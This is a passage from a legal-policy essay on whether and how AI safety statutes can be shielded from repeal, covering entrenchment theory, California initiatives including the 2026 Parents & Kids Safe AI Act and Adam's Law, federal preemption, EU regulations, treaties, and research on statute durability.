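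Posner and Vermeule compare Congress with the board of a company. Directors also serve limited terms, yet they can sign contracts that last long after they leave. Eule explains the difference by arguing that shareholders want directors to have this power, whereas the people do not want Congress to have it. Posner and Vermeule see no evidence for his claim about the people. They add that if a legislature's mandate ended at the next election, every statute it passed should end then too.

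Eule has a fair answer to the last point. An ordinary statute passed in 2027 stays in force in 2031 only if the 2031 majority leaves it in place, and R would take that choice away. He has more trouble grounding this argument in the Constitution. He relies on the clauses that set House elections every two years and give senators six-year terms. Those clauses would stop members of Congress from extending their own terms, as the British Parliament did in 1716 when it replaced three-year terms with seven-year ones. But they do not limit how long a law may last or how hard it may be to repeal.

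Posner and Vermeule's most interesting argument compares two ways to keep bicycles out of a park. One Congress bans them and requires a two-thirds vote to lift the ban. Another replaces the smooth paths with gravel. Later majorities want to let cyclists in, but the first cannot reach two-thirds and the second is unwilling to pay for new paths, so both are stuck with an earlier legislature's choice. Posner and Vermeule ask why the gravel should be acceptable if the two-thirds clause is not. Every Congress leaves its successors with debts, buildings and institutions that are expensive to undo, and many laws last because powerful groups come to depend on them, an effect legal scholars call functional entrenchment.

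The law professor Michael Klarman had drawn a distinction that might answer Posner and Vermeule. As they quote him, today's majority may govern the present in ways that unavoidably affect the future, but should not seek "direct control over the future" when governing the present does not require it. They reply that a credible commitment is a present benefit, as real as the pleasant look of a gravel path. The reply works against Klarman's wording, because a government that can borrow more cheaply today benefits today.

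But the gravel and the two-thirds clause differ in who decides. Gravel makes it more expensive to let cyclists in, but a simple majority can choose to spend the money. R lets a minority block the change. If 66 senators thought outside testing had become pointless and were ready to accept all the consequences of ending it, the other 34 could still refuse. A critic of entrenchment can therefore accept government contracts, which Posner and Vermeule call similar to entrenchment. A legislature can break a contract by simple majority, though it usually has to pay damages. They show that every legislature burdens its successors, but not that a minority veto is just another burden.

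### Mistakes and special interests

A veto is most harmful when the protected law turns out to be wrong. Doran quotes Eule's complaint that entrenchment "prevents those with the greatest knowledge of societal needs from acting". In the notes, Eule recounts the story of the biblical king Ahasuerus, who ordered all the Jews in his kingdom killed. Queen Esther convinced him that this was a mistake, but he told her that a royal edict could not be revoked. He instead issued a second edict that let the Jews defend themselves, and more than 75,000 people died. Roberts and Chemerinsky fear what a "temporary radical majority" might do with the power to entrench, and want each legislature to reassess old policies as conditions change.

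Posner and Vermeule answer that a reckless majority can already do lasting damage in other ways, such as giving away the treasury, abolishing the armed forces or selling public land for a fraction of its value. Nobody proposes to take away Congress's power over money or land for that reason, and legislatures rarely do such things. Posner and Vermeule also doubt that a simple majority would bind its successors without a broad consensus.

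The comparison is fair for acts that are hard to reverse anyway. But most bad laws do harm only until someone repeals them, and entrenchment would remove that limit. A legislature also gives up unusually little by entrenching a law. A Congress that gives away the treasury has no money left for its own plans, whereas a bill's sponsors lose almost nothing by adding R. The expectation of broad consensus is hard to reconcile with a proposal that requires only a simple majority. New Zealand's Labour and Green parties, for example, entrenched their water clause without the main opposition's support.

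Sterk warns of unfairness between generations and of special interests abusing the same power. An industry would presumably lobby harder for a privilege that later legislatures could not easily remove. Posner and Vermeule reply that the industry would then spend less each year on defending the privilege, so total lobbying might not rise. They may be right, but total lobbying is a poor measure of the damage. A tax break that lasts forty years because nobody can repeal it may involve less lobbying than one that Congress abolishes after ten, and still cost the public far more.

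Posner and Vermeule have a better argument, that these complaints apply to constitutions too. Every constitution lets a minority block a majority and keeps old decisions in force after circumstances change. Defenders of the US Constitution usually answer that the people adopted it through specially elected conventions. But Eule's notes cite Noah Webster, who observed around the time of the Constitution's adoption that conventions consisted largely of the same men as legislatures and were "neither wiser nor better". Even so, the Constitution needed the approval of nine states, and amendments need much wider support than an ordinary bill. A simple majority that passes R has not shown such broad support.

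### Symmetric entrenchment

Rappaport and McGinnis propose to close that gap with symmetric entrenchment, under which a law may require a supermajority for repeal only if it passed by the same supermajority. They treat this as a strong presumption about which entrenchments are desirable, and see it as a compromise between banning entrenchment and letting any majority entrench what it likes.

As drafted, the model clause is asymmetric, because a simple majority can pass it but repeal requires two-thirds. A party with 230 House seats could entrench its programme there without votes from any other party. Under a symmetric version, which would also require two-thirds for passage, it would need 60 more votes, mostly from its opponents.

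The equal threshold is meant to screen out bad laws before they pass, because the additional votes have to come from people with different interests. A law that serves only one party, or an industry allied with it, is less likely to win those votes, and a brief surge in one party's fortunes is less likely to supply them. Rappaport and McGinnis expect the laws that pass to be better on average, which would compensate for the added danger of making them hard to repeal. Symmetry also removes the temptation for the party in power to protect its preferences with a higher threshold that only its successors must meet.

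New Zealand's Parliament already has such a rule, and the water episode exposed a weakness in it. When Labour and the Greens could not get enough support for a 75 per cent threshold, they settled for 60, which they could reach on their own. An equal threshold blocks very little if the sponsors can set it just below their own share of the seats. Rappaport and McGinnis's argument therefore depends on a threshold high enough that the sponsors must win over opponents, and preferably one that the sponsors do not choose.

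Some AI safety laws might pass the test. The Illinois act, for instance, passed both houses with far more than two-thirds of the votes. But a lopsided vote is only indirect evidence of a law's quality. Legislators of both parties may rush to support a bad law after a disaster, or agree on one that burdens people with little political influence.

Symmetry does not answer the objection about time either. If 67 senators approve P in 2027 and 66 oppose it in 2031, the remaining 34 can still keep it in force. The first vote may have been unusually broad, but the voters of 2031 had no say in it. Symmetric entrenchment therefore addresses Roberts and Chemerinsky's fear of radical majorities, and Sterk's of special interests, better than it addresses Eule's argument about limited mandates. Rappaport and McGinnis also think Congress has no power to entrench a statute, so they would consider R invalid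 even if the vote were unanimous.

### Why the remaining changes are small

Both sides of the debate mostly ask whether a later legislature could change an entrenched law. Gilbert asked how far it could change the law once it had the votes. In *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* (2017), he argues that entrenchment makes change rarer and limits any changes to small steps.

Gilbert's model has seven voters, but this example uses nine legislators because six of nine is exactly two-thirds, which makes the comparison with R easier. The legislators hold positions 1 to 9 on a scale of how strict outside testing should be, with 1 the most lenient. Current policy is at 2. Each legislator votes for whichever option is closer to their own position.

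Suppose a majority of five is enough. The legislators at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 are the easiest five to win over to stricter testing. The one at 5 is the hardest of them to please and therefore decides how far the change can go. Current policy is three steps below 5, so this legislator will accept any stricter policy that is less than three steps above 5. The majority can therefore move policy almost to 8.

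If the law requires six votes, the legislator at 4 must also agree. Policy is two steps from that position, so the limit falls to just under 6. With seven votes, the legislator at 3 decides, and policy can move almost to 4. In general, if policy is at q and the deciding legislator is at a higher position d, policy can move as far as just under 2d − q.

| Votes needed | Position of the deciding legislator | How far policy can move from 2 | Where policy is stable |
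|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | almost to 8 | only at 5 |
| 6 | 4 | almost to 6 | from 4 to 6 |
| 7 | 3 | almost to 4 | from 3 to 7 |
| 8 | 2 | no change possible | from 2 to 8 |

The last column shows the familiar effect of entrenchment. Under majority rule, policy may move around, but it settles only at 5, the middle legislator's position. With a higher threshold, it can settle at more positions, including some that most legislators dislike. The third column shows the effect that Gilbert added. Each additional vote has to come from a legislator closer to the status quo, who supports only modest changes.

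These two effects together can produce what Gilbert calls entrenchment failure. Suppose six votes are needed and policy rests at 4. As opinion gradually shifts, every legislator moves one step towards stricter testing, and they now stand at 2 to 10 with the middle one at 6. The deciding legislator is at 5, so policy can move anywhere between 4 and 6. If it moves to 5 and opinion shifts again, the same thing happens. The law keeps changing, as it would under majority rule, but never reaches the middle legislator's position, so entrenchment makes it neither stable nor responsive.

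A sudden change of opinion has a different result. If all nine legislators moved four steps at once, to positions 5 to 13, the deciding legislator would be at 8. Policy could then jump from 4 to the new middle position of 9 in a single vote. An entrenched law can therefore change drastically after a shock, but it adjusts poorly to a slow trend.

Texas offers suggestive evidence for the theory. Amending its constitution requires a legislative supermajority and a popular vote. In 2007 the state allowed a property tax exemption for totally disabled veterans, and further amendments in 2011, 2013 and 2015 each extended it a little, first to some surviving spouses, then to certain partially disabled veterans, then to more spouses.

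Gilbert also used data that he and a co-author had collected on American ballots with two conflicting proposals. In 24 of 37 cases, the proposal closer to existing law won more votes. If each case were a coin toss, that proposal would win 24 or more times in about one of every twenty sets of 37. The results suggest that milder proposals attract wider support, but they do not directly compare laws passed under different thresholds. Gilbert acknowledges that data for such a comparison hardly exist, because legislatures do not vote on every alternative they might have passed.

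The model also assumes that legislators vote on one issue at a time and find it difficult to bargain. In Congress, supporters of stricter tests might win a reluctant colleague's vote by adding money for a research centre in that colleague's state. Such trades would allow larger steps than those in the table, so Gilbert's effect is probably weaker for large bills covering many subjects than for a single amendment to P.

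If the model is even roughly right, it strengthens the concern about special interests, as Gilbert notes, because a group that entrenches a favour can expect later legislatures to trim it only slightly. The model also shows a drawback of symmetric entrenchment. When six votes are needed to enact a law as well as to repeal it, legislators who start from 2 cannot get past 6, although a simple majority could have gone almost to 8. The higher threshold therefore blocks drastic laws, even good ones.

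R would have a similar effect on attempts to improve P. Because "repeal" in R covers amendment, a majority that wanted stricter tests would need two-thirds of each house, just like a majority that wanted none. A drafter could instead let a simple majority strengthen P but not weaken it. Someone would then have to decide whether each amendment strengthened or weakened P, and a bill that replaced one kind of test with another might plausibly count as either.

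## Which legal routes do put an AI rule beyond the next legislature's reach?

A clause restricting repeal of an AI safety rule does not bind a later Parliament or Congress, because the later legislature has the same authority as the one that wrote the clause. The rule can bind later legislatures if it comes from a lawmaker they cannot override, such as the voters or the framers of a constitution. Even then the rule is not permanent, because whoever holds the power of repeal can still use it.

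### Laws made by voters

An initiative statute is a law that citizens propose by petition and enact by majority vote. It ranks no higher than a statute passed by the legislature, and it cannot alter the state constitution, as SCOCAblog's *No, you can't abolish a constitutional power by statutory initiative* explains. It is protected from later legislatures only if a separate rule limits who may change it, and many states have no such rule. According to the fact-checking site Gigafact, legislatures in 11 of the 21 states that allow these initiatives may amend or repeal them at any time. In those states, an initiative would protect P no better than an ordinary statute.

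California is much stricter. Article II, section 10(c) of its constitution, as printed in Justia's *California Constitution*, requires voters to approve any change the legislature makes to an initiative statute, "unless the initiative statute permits amendment or repeal without the electors' approval". An initiative's drafters therefore decide how freely the legislature can change it. If they include no such permission, the legislature can only pass a bill by simple majority and ask the voters to approve it. The legislature gained that power through a 1946 amendment, described in Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 12, Legislative Alteration of Voter-Approved Initiatives Amendment (1946)*.

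SCOCAblog's *How California lives with two legislatures* treats the electorate as a second legislature that has the final say. Without section 10(c), the two bodies could keep repealing each other's laws indefinitely. The section does not restrain voters, who can repeal an earlier initiative with a later one by simple majority, so they cannot bind their successors either.

California's courts enforce the rule against the legislature. In 1996 voters legalised medical cannabis through Proposition 215, which set no limit on quantity and contained no amendment clause. The legislature later capped the dried cannabis a patient could normally hold at eight ounces, and prosecutors relied on the cap at the trial of a patient, Patrick Kelly. In *People v. Kelly* (2010) the state's supreme court held that the legislature could not use the cap to narrow the defence that voters had created, even though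 it had not changed the text of Proposition 215. SCOCAblog's *The Blattner doctrine* gives the general rule that any statute operating within an initiative's scope counts as an amendment of it.

Arizona's rule is stricter still, and grew out of a similar dispute. Voters there approved the medical use of marijuana in 1996, and the legislature blocked it the following year pending federal approval of the drug. In 1998 voters responded with the Voter Protection Act, an amendment to the state constitution that forbids the legislature to repeal a measure voters have approved. The legislature may amend such a measure only if the change furthers the measure's purposes and wins three-quarters of each house (45 of 60 representatives and 23 of 30 senators). Unlike in California, the drafters of a measure cannot waive this protection.

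The Arizona rule also covers laws that the legislature sends to the ballot. A simple majority of legislators could therefore refer P to the voters, and if the voters approved it, no later legislature could repeal it alone. This is close to what the sponsors of R want, except that the voters have to agree.

### Amendments that further a measure's purposes

Many California initiatives let the legislature amend them if the change furthers the initiative's purposes. Courts decide whether it does, and they have sometimes ruled that an amendment did not, even though it had the required votes.

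Proposition 103 of 1988 cut insurance premiums and made insurers seek approval for their rates. It let the legislature amend it by a two-thirds vote of each house, but only to further its purposes. The legislature soon exempted surety insurance, which guarantees, for example, that a contractor will finish a job. In *Amwest v. Wilson* (1995), the state's supreme court said it would uphold an amendment if any reasonable reading showed that it furthered the initiative's purposes. The court still struck down the exemption, because releasing a whole class of insurers from the rate rules did not further those purposes.

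A later dispute over the same initiative more closely resembles an industry trying to loosen its own rules. In 2003, at Mercury Insurance's urging, the legislature let car insurers give a discount to drivers who had been continuously insured with any company. A court of appeal struck down the change in 2005 because drivers without previous insurance would in effect have paid more, which Proposition 103 forbade. Mercury then funded a ballot measure to allow such a discount in 2010, and its chairman funded another in 2012. Each campaign cost more than $15 million, and voters rejected both measures.

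Proposition 22, from 2020, shows how tightly an initiative's drafters can limit the legislature's power to amend it. The measure let Uber, Lyft and similar companies treat their drivers as independent contractors. The companies had lost in the legislature the year before, so they used the initiative to protect themselves from it, spending more than $200 million on the campaign. The legislature can amend the measure only consistently with its purpose and only by a seven-eighths vote of each house, a threshold Gigafact calls unusually high. Eleven of the 80 members of the Assembly, the lower house, can therefore block a change.

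Proposition 24, a privacy law, lets a simple majority of each house amend it, but again only to further its purposes, so a majority may strengthen the law but not weaken it. Its sponsor, the property developer Alastair Mactaggart, had withdrawn an earlier initiative in 2018 when the legislature passed a privacy statute instead. He returned to the ballot because he feared that lobbyists would weaken that statute.

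Drafters cannot extend the protection simply by defining more laws as amendments. Proposition 22 classed any statute allowing somebody to bargain collectively for drivers as an amendment, which would need a seven-eighths vote. A court of appeal held in 2023 that the proposition's definitions of an amendment were unconstitutional. According to Daily Journal's *Castellanos v. State of California*, the court's reason was that they intruded on the legislature's power and on judges' authority to interpret the law. In 2025 the legislature passed an ordinary bill giving rideshare drivers a right to unionise.

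### The Parents & Kids Safe AI Act

In 2026 OpenAI tried to use this route for a law about its own products. The dispute began after Governor Newsom's October 2025 veto of a bill on children's use of chatbots. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety* reports that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had co-sponsored the bill and that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it.

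Common Sense filed an initiative on 22 October that would have barred minors from certain chatbots and let families claim damages for harm. OpenAI filed its own on 5 December. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law. The legislature could have amended Common Sense's initiative by a simple majority but would have needed two-thirds to amend OpenAI's, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*. If both had passed, the one with more votes would have voided the other.

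On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced a joint measure. Their text, filed with the California Attorney General as the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), would have required companies to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children every year, offer parental controls and pay for independent audits. Only the attorney general could have enforced these new duties. Section 4(b) followed OpenAI's approach to amendment, allowing changes by two-thirds of the members of each house with the governor's signature, if they "are consistent with and further the purposes of the measure". It did not mention repeal, which would presumably have needed the voters' approval.

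| Law | Assembly votes to amend (of 80) | Senate votes to amend (of 40) | Must the change further its purposes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | 41 | 21 | No |
| Proposition 24 (2020) | 41 | 21 | Yes |
| Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (never enacted) | 54 | 27 | Yes |
| Proposition 22 (2020) | 70 | 35 | Yes |

The measure's text amended California's Business and Professions Code, and the California Secretary of State (2026) labelled it an "Initiative Statute" needing 546,651 signatures. A constitutional amendment would have needed 874,641. CalMatters nevertheless wrote that the measure would amend the state constitution, and KQED reported that State Senator Steve Padilla opposed putting the law there because it would then be too hard to update. His worry still applied to the statute, though less strongly, because of section 4(b).

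John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a group that has sponsored AI laws, suspected that this was part of the measure's appeal to OpenAI. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, he argued that a two-thirds rule would make stronger regulation difficult, if not impossible, while the technology kept creating new dangers. His group and another had also written to lawmakers about the measure's narrow definition of "severe harm", which covered significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence but not emotional distress. If voters had approved that definition, 27 Assembly members or 14 senators could have stopped the legislature from widening it.

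A wider definition might also have failed the purpose test. The act's stated purposes included protecting children, but also encouraging innovation and supporting "economic progress". A company could have argued in court that a costly new duty upset the balance the voters had approved, and a legislature that wanted to relax a duty could have cited the same words. How well a purpose clause protects a safety rule depends on how its drafters describe the purpose, and one of this act's drafters was a company the rule would bind.

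The measure never reached the ballot. The state cleared it for signature gathering on 10 February, and two days later a joint statement published by the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead. The petition remained open, however, and in March a coalition that included the privacy group EPIC (2026) urged OpenAI to withdraw it fully. The official record contains no withdrawal. On 21 August, a state elections analyst notified counties that the petition had failed because its sponsors had filed too few signatures (Hackeling, *Failure of 2013, Related to Artificial Intelligence and Child Safety*, 2026). Common Sense's original petition had failed for the same reason in July (Hackeling, *Failure of 2002, Related to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

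### Adam's Law

The legislature instead passed SB 1119, which Padilla and two Assembly members wrote. The bill is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) dates its introduction to 17 February, five days after news that OpenAI was giving up its initiative. Newsom signed it on 10 September.

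Like the abandoned initiative, Adam's Law includes age checks, risk assessments and audits, but it goes further in some respects. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, it lets families sue over several kinds of violation and makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harmful outputs, including emotionally manipulative ones. OpenAI still supported it, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The company had helped shape the bill, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic does not allow users under 18 and negotiated its way out of the bill's duties, according to Forlini (2026) in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*.

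The vote on Adam's Law is a rough test of Bennett's objection. The bill passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, well above the 27 and 54 that section 4(b) would have required, so the threshold alone would not have stopped it if the initiative had already been law. But the bill might have failed the purpose test, because only the attorney general could enforce the new duties under the initiative, and a company could have argued that lawsuits by families contradicted this arrangement.

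Section 4(b) would also have changed the bargaining. To defeat Adam's Law, its opponents had to persuade half of one house. Under section 4(b), they would have needed only a third, so legislators might have conceded more to the companies before the final vote. Bennett was right that the clause favoured whoever liked the original text, though "impossible" was too strong.

Adam's Law itself has no such protection. A later legislature can weaken it with 41 votes in the Assembly, 21 in the Senate and the governor's signature.

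### The model clause on a California ballot

Suppose California voters approve P and R in November 2028, the next regular election at which initiatives can appear. R would then make repeal easier, the opposite of what its drafter intended. In an ordinary statute, R is meant to raise the number of Assembly votes needed for repeal from 41 to 54. But if an initiative has no amendment clause, legislators cannot repeal it without voter approval, even by a unanimous vote. R would let two-thirds of them repeal P without that approval. R also has no purpose test, so they could abolish outside testing altogether.

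R could not stop the voters from repealing P, though its wording, "Only a vote of two-thirds of each house", may seem to. The state constitution lets a majority of voters enact an initiative, and a statute cannot change the constitution.

A better clause would follow Proposition 24:

(A) A majority of each house may amend P if the amendment furthers independent testing of frontier models before release.

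In 2031 the legislature votes by 45 to 35 and 24 to 16 to let developers test their own models, and the governor signs the bill. A developer releases an untested model, and a campaign group asks a court to enforce P. The group would probably win, though it would almost certainly lose in Britain or against a repeal by Congress. The new law amends P because it permits what P forbids, and replacing outside testers with the developer's own staff cannot plausibly further independent testing. The equal authority of the two legislatures would not matter because the court would be applying the state constitution.

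Some changes would be harder to judge. The legislature might raise the computing threshold in the definition of "frontier model" on the grounds that testers should concentrate on the most dangerous systems. *Amwest* suggests that a court would reject an amendment that removed most developers from the law. But a modest rise in the threshold, or a switch from testing each model to auditing the company, might survive that case's lenient test.

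Opponents could still try to undo P at the ballot. The legislature could vote by simple majority to put a repeal to the voters, or developers could collect signatures for one. Ballotpedia put the average cost in 2024 at $15.08 per required signature. At that rate, the 546,651 signatures needed in 2026 would have cost about $8.2 million, a small sum for a large AI company. Winning the vote through spending is harder, as Mercury found, although the companies behind Proposition 22 did it. Developers could also put a weaker rival measure on the 2028 ballot, with a clause like the ones Common Sense and OpenAI wrote, that would void P if the rival won more votes.

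The legislature could also cut the enforcing agency's budget, as Congress could. An initiative that lets citizens sue is less vulnerable to such cuts than one that relies entirely on the state for enforcement.

### Constitutional amendment

Writing P into the California constitution would protect it a little more. The legislature would need two-thirds of each house to put a repeal to the voters, instead of the simple majority needed for an initiative statute. Citizens who wanted repeal would need signatures equal to 8 per cent of the votes in the last election for governor, instead of 5 per cent. In either case, a simple majority of voters would decide.

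An amendment to the US Constitution would bind Congress and every state. Only another amendment could repeal it, and that has happened only once. The Eighteenth Amendment banned the manufacture and sale of "intoxicating liquors" from 1920, and the Twenty-first ended the ban in December 1933.

Congress had loosened Prohibition months earlier without amending the Constitution. The Eighteenth Amendment did not define "intoxicating", so the definition came from a statute, which covered drinks with as little as half a per cent of alcohol. In March 1933 Congress passed a law allowing beer of up to 3.2 per cent, and brewers were selling it by April. A constitutional version of P would have the same weakness if it left the definition of "frontier model" or "outside safety test" to ordinary legislation. If it defined both terms itself, the definitions would be very hard to update as the technology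 changed.

Britain has no entrenched constitution to amend. Parliament would first have to persuade the courts to accept one, and Wade thought a statute could not do that.

### Federal preemption

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state statutes, state constitutions and voter initiatives. A federal AI statute would therefore bind every state legislature, but a later Congress could repeal it by ordinary bill.

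The effect on safety depends on how Congress writes the law. Congress can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules but not weaker ones, or a ceiling, which prevents states from going further. It can also bar state rules on a subject without putting any federal duty in their place, which would end a Californian P even if every voter in the state had supported it.

Recent proposals have mostly aimed to restrict the states. In December 2025, after the Senate rejected a freeze on state AI laws, President Trump ordered officials to prepare a federal law that would preempt state laws conflicting with his policy. The order exempted child safety, so a law like Adam's would probably have been safer than P. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations, and Senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft bill that also included preemption provisions.

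None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Senate with a Democratic majority, where most bills still need 60 votes.

AI companies have worked at both the state and federal levels. Forlini reports that in 2025 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote in support of a national approach and strongly suggested that the company favoured a moratorium on state AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave tens of millions of dollars to a political fund that opposed such laws. A year later the company was negotiating over Adam's Law. A developer that could not defeat P in California might find it cheaper to lobby Congress for preemption than to persuade a majority of the state's voters.

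### European Union regulations

An EU regulation binds the parliaments of all 27 member states. It applies without a national statute and prevails over national laws passed later. The EU's highest court established that precedence in *Costa v ENEL* (1964). An Italian lawyer who had refused to pay an electricity bill argued that Italy broke European law when it nationalised the electricity industry, under a law passed after it joined the European Communities. The Italian government replied that its courts had to apply Italian law, but the European court held that a member state could not use a later statute to override the treaty it had joined.

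If P were part of the EU's AI Act, no majority in the French parliament could release French developers from it. A French government that wanted to end the test would have to either persuade other governments to change the regulation or take France out of the EU.

The EU's institutions can amend the regulation, but this takes more agreement than an ordinary vote in a national parliament. The European Commission normally has to propose the change, and a majority of the European Parliament has to approve it. In the Council, where national ministers vote, the change needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Even so, the EU postponed some of the AI Act's duties in 2026.

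EU law can also block a national safety rule. The AI Act sets common rules for the single market and generally stops member states from adding their own restrictions on the AI systems it covers. A French P that went beyond the act might therefore be unenforceable from the start, much as a federal ceiling would defeat a Californian one.

### Treaties

A treaty binds a country towards other countries, but often not in its own courts. In the United States, a treaty and a federal statute have equal rank, so the later one prevails. In 1888, Congress cancelled all the official certificates that entitled Chinese labourers to return to the country after a trip abroad. Chae Chan Ping, who had lived in San Francisco for twelve years, was at sea on his way back from China with one of these certificates. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1889, although it accepted that the law contradicted treaties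 with China protecting Chinese residents' right to come and go.

A treaty containing P would need the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, but a later Congress could override it within the United States with a simple majority and the president's signature. Some treaties have no effect in American courts until Congress passes an implementing statute. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, and courts have been unwilling to stop them.

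In the United Kingdom, the government makes treaties, but they do not change domestic law until Parliament enacts them, so a British P based on a treaty would be an ordinary Act. British judges try to read later Acts consistently with the country's treaty obligations, but if Parliament repealed P in plain words, they would apply the repeal.

The first binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. The treaty sets out broad duties on human rights, democracy and risk management, but it does not require developers to have their models tested by outsiders before release. A member country may withdraw by giving notice.

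A stricter treaty could still discourage repeal. If the United States and China each required outside tests only if the other did too, a Congress that repealed P would free both American and Chinese developers from the tests. That might deter legislators who would readily repeal a purely domestic law. An American court would apply the repeal, so the deterrent would be China's likely response.

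## What makes statutes last in practice, and how have AI laws fared?

Congress could abolish Social Security, the American public pension scheme, with an ordinary bill, yet the scheme has lasted since 1935. Congress tried to protect the Medicare savings board with a three-fifths rule, but the board lasted less than eight years. Formal protection seems to be a poor predictor of how long a law will survive. Political scientists have studied more than a century of American legislation to find better predictors, and AI laws now have a short record of their own.

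### How often Congress undoes its laws

Ragusa and Birkhead counted 89 major repeals by Congress between 1877 and 2012, or between one and two for each two-year Congress (*Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*). No official publication lists repealed laws, so they built on a 2010 paper and compiled their own list from old newspapers and reference books, as they describe in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015). The list includes the repeal of the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s and of several New Deal statutes after Republicans won Congress in 1994. Major repeals are therefore uncommon, but the count doesn't measure what share of major laws are eventually repealed.

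Ragusa and Birkhead then used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to find out what made repeal more or less likely. Tax laws were especially likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war. Repeal also became more likely as the coalition that passed a law lost seats, and less likely when the House and Senate were far apart politically.

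The strongest predictors of repeal were characteristics of the majority party. Repeal was most likely when that party was united and had just returned from a long period in the minority, as the Republicans had in 1995. In the model, a one-standard-deviation increase in Republican unity that year roughly tripled the probability of repeal (a rise of 208 per cent). Greater unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both houses throughout the previous decade.

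Even when a law stays in force, Congress can amend it. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied why Congress amends some significant laws soon after passing them and leaves others alone. They found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. In a later project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, they add that Congress is quicker to amend laws passed under divided government, when different parties control the presidency and at least one chamber of Congress.

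Laws passed by compromise may be amended sooner because a compromise, though it gives both parties a share in the law, also leaves both with something they would like to change. A coalition in full control can write the law it wants. Maltzman and Shipan count amendments that strengthen a law as well as those that weaken it, so early amendment is not always a defeat for the sponsors.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied spending programmes rather than statutes. They followed every domestic programme that the federal government created between 1971 and 2003, and concluded in 2010 that such programmes are far from permanent. A programme was more likely to end or shrink once the party balance in Congress had shifted from what it was when the programme began.

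Close votes on state ballots allow a cleaner comparison, because a measure that wins 51 per cent of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49. Among American state measures since 1900 that came within 2.5 points of the threshold for passing, just under 80 per cent of those that passed were in force a century later, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that failed. The most likely reason is that politicians and the public turned to other subjects after the vote and left the policy unchanged. Policies that attracted more interest afterwards were somewhat less likely to last.

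These findings are mostly discouraging for an AI safety statute. If Congress passed P in 2027, it would probably need senators from both parties to reach 60 votes, and Maltzman and Shipan found that laws written by diverse coalitions are less durable. AI is also likely to keep drawing attention. The number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of how states govern AI.

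### Laws that build their own support

A legislature can do more than hope for inattention. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, describe three ways of making a policy hard to reverse without touching the rules for repeal:

- It can strengthen the policy's allies or weaken its opponents.
- It can change who belongs to the political community, for instance through immigration law or the admission of new states.
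- It can move decisions to a court, an agency or an international body that is more sympathetic to the policy.

Social Security is their main example of a law that created its own supporters. Workers pay into the programme throughout their careers, so each has a claim that repeal would cancel, and the number of claimants grows every year. President Franklin Roosevelt intended this, saying that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the programme.

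In 2011 the Republican majority in Wisconsin's legislature weakened its opponents by sharply restricting collective bargaining for public-sector unions, which generally supply Democratic candidates with money and volunteers. The law exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. The state senate's majority leader said openly that, without union money, President Obama would find it much harder to win re-election.

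The Affordable Care Act of 2010 offers a comparison of formal and functional protection within a single statute. The Medicare board had only formal protection, which did not save it. The parts of the act that extended health insurance to roughly 20 million people had no special protection. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both houses, and they used budget reconciliation so that a simple majority would suffice. The Senate still rejected their last repeal bill, 51 to 49.

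Benefits protect a law only if people receive them before they feel the costs. In 1988 Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act by large majorities in both houses. It promised older Americans better insurance against very large medical bills and charged the wealthier among them a new premium. The premium began before most of the benefits, and many pensioners already had similar coverage. They protested, and Congress repealed most of the act in December 1989, less than eighteen months after it became law.

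### Why courts stop only one kind

Levinson and Sachs think public law treats strategies for entrenching policy inconsistently. They imagine a coalition in Congress that wants strict climate rules and expects to lose power soon. It could seek a constitutional amendment, declare its statute unrepealable, or change election law to help its own candidates. It could also create a market in emissions permits, so that firms holding permits would defend the scheme, or give wide powers to a friendly agency. The coalition might regard these as substitutes, but courts would refuse to enforce the unrepealable statute and generally leave the permit market alone.

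Levinson and Sachs consider whether formal entrenchment is treated differently because it does more harm, has fewer good uses or is easier to recognise, and find none of these explanations fully persuasive. Their case on harm is strong, because a formally entrenched statute would affect one policy, while a law that weakens the other party's supporters can affect every policy decided at the next election. A federal appeals court nevertheless upheld the Wisconsin law in 2013.

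The distinction is easier to defend for programmes like Social Security. As with Posner and Vermeule's gravel path, a simple majority can still undo them if it accepts the consequences, whereas R would give a minority a veto. A court can also deny effect to R just by reading it and applying the later statute. To police functional entrenchment, it would have to decide whether legislators gave people a benefit to help them or to win their support, and nearly every benefit does both.

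Levinson and Sachs acknowledge that entrenchment becomes hard to separate from ordinary politics once the idea extends beyond formal rules. This is a good reason for courts to tolerate laws that build support by serving people. It is a weaker reason to tolerate laws designed to keep opponents from winning elections, the laws against which their criticism is most convincing.

### Superstatutes and constitutions that change

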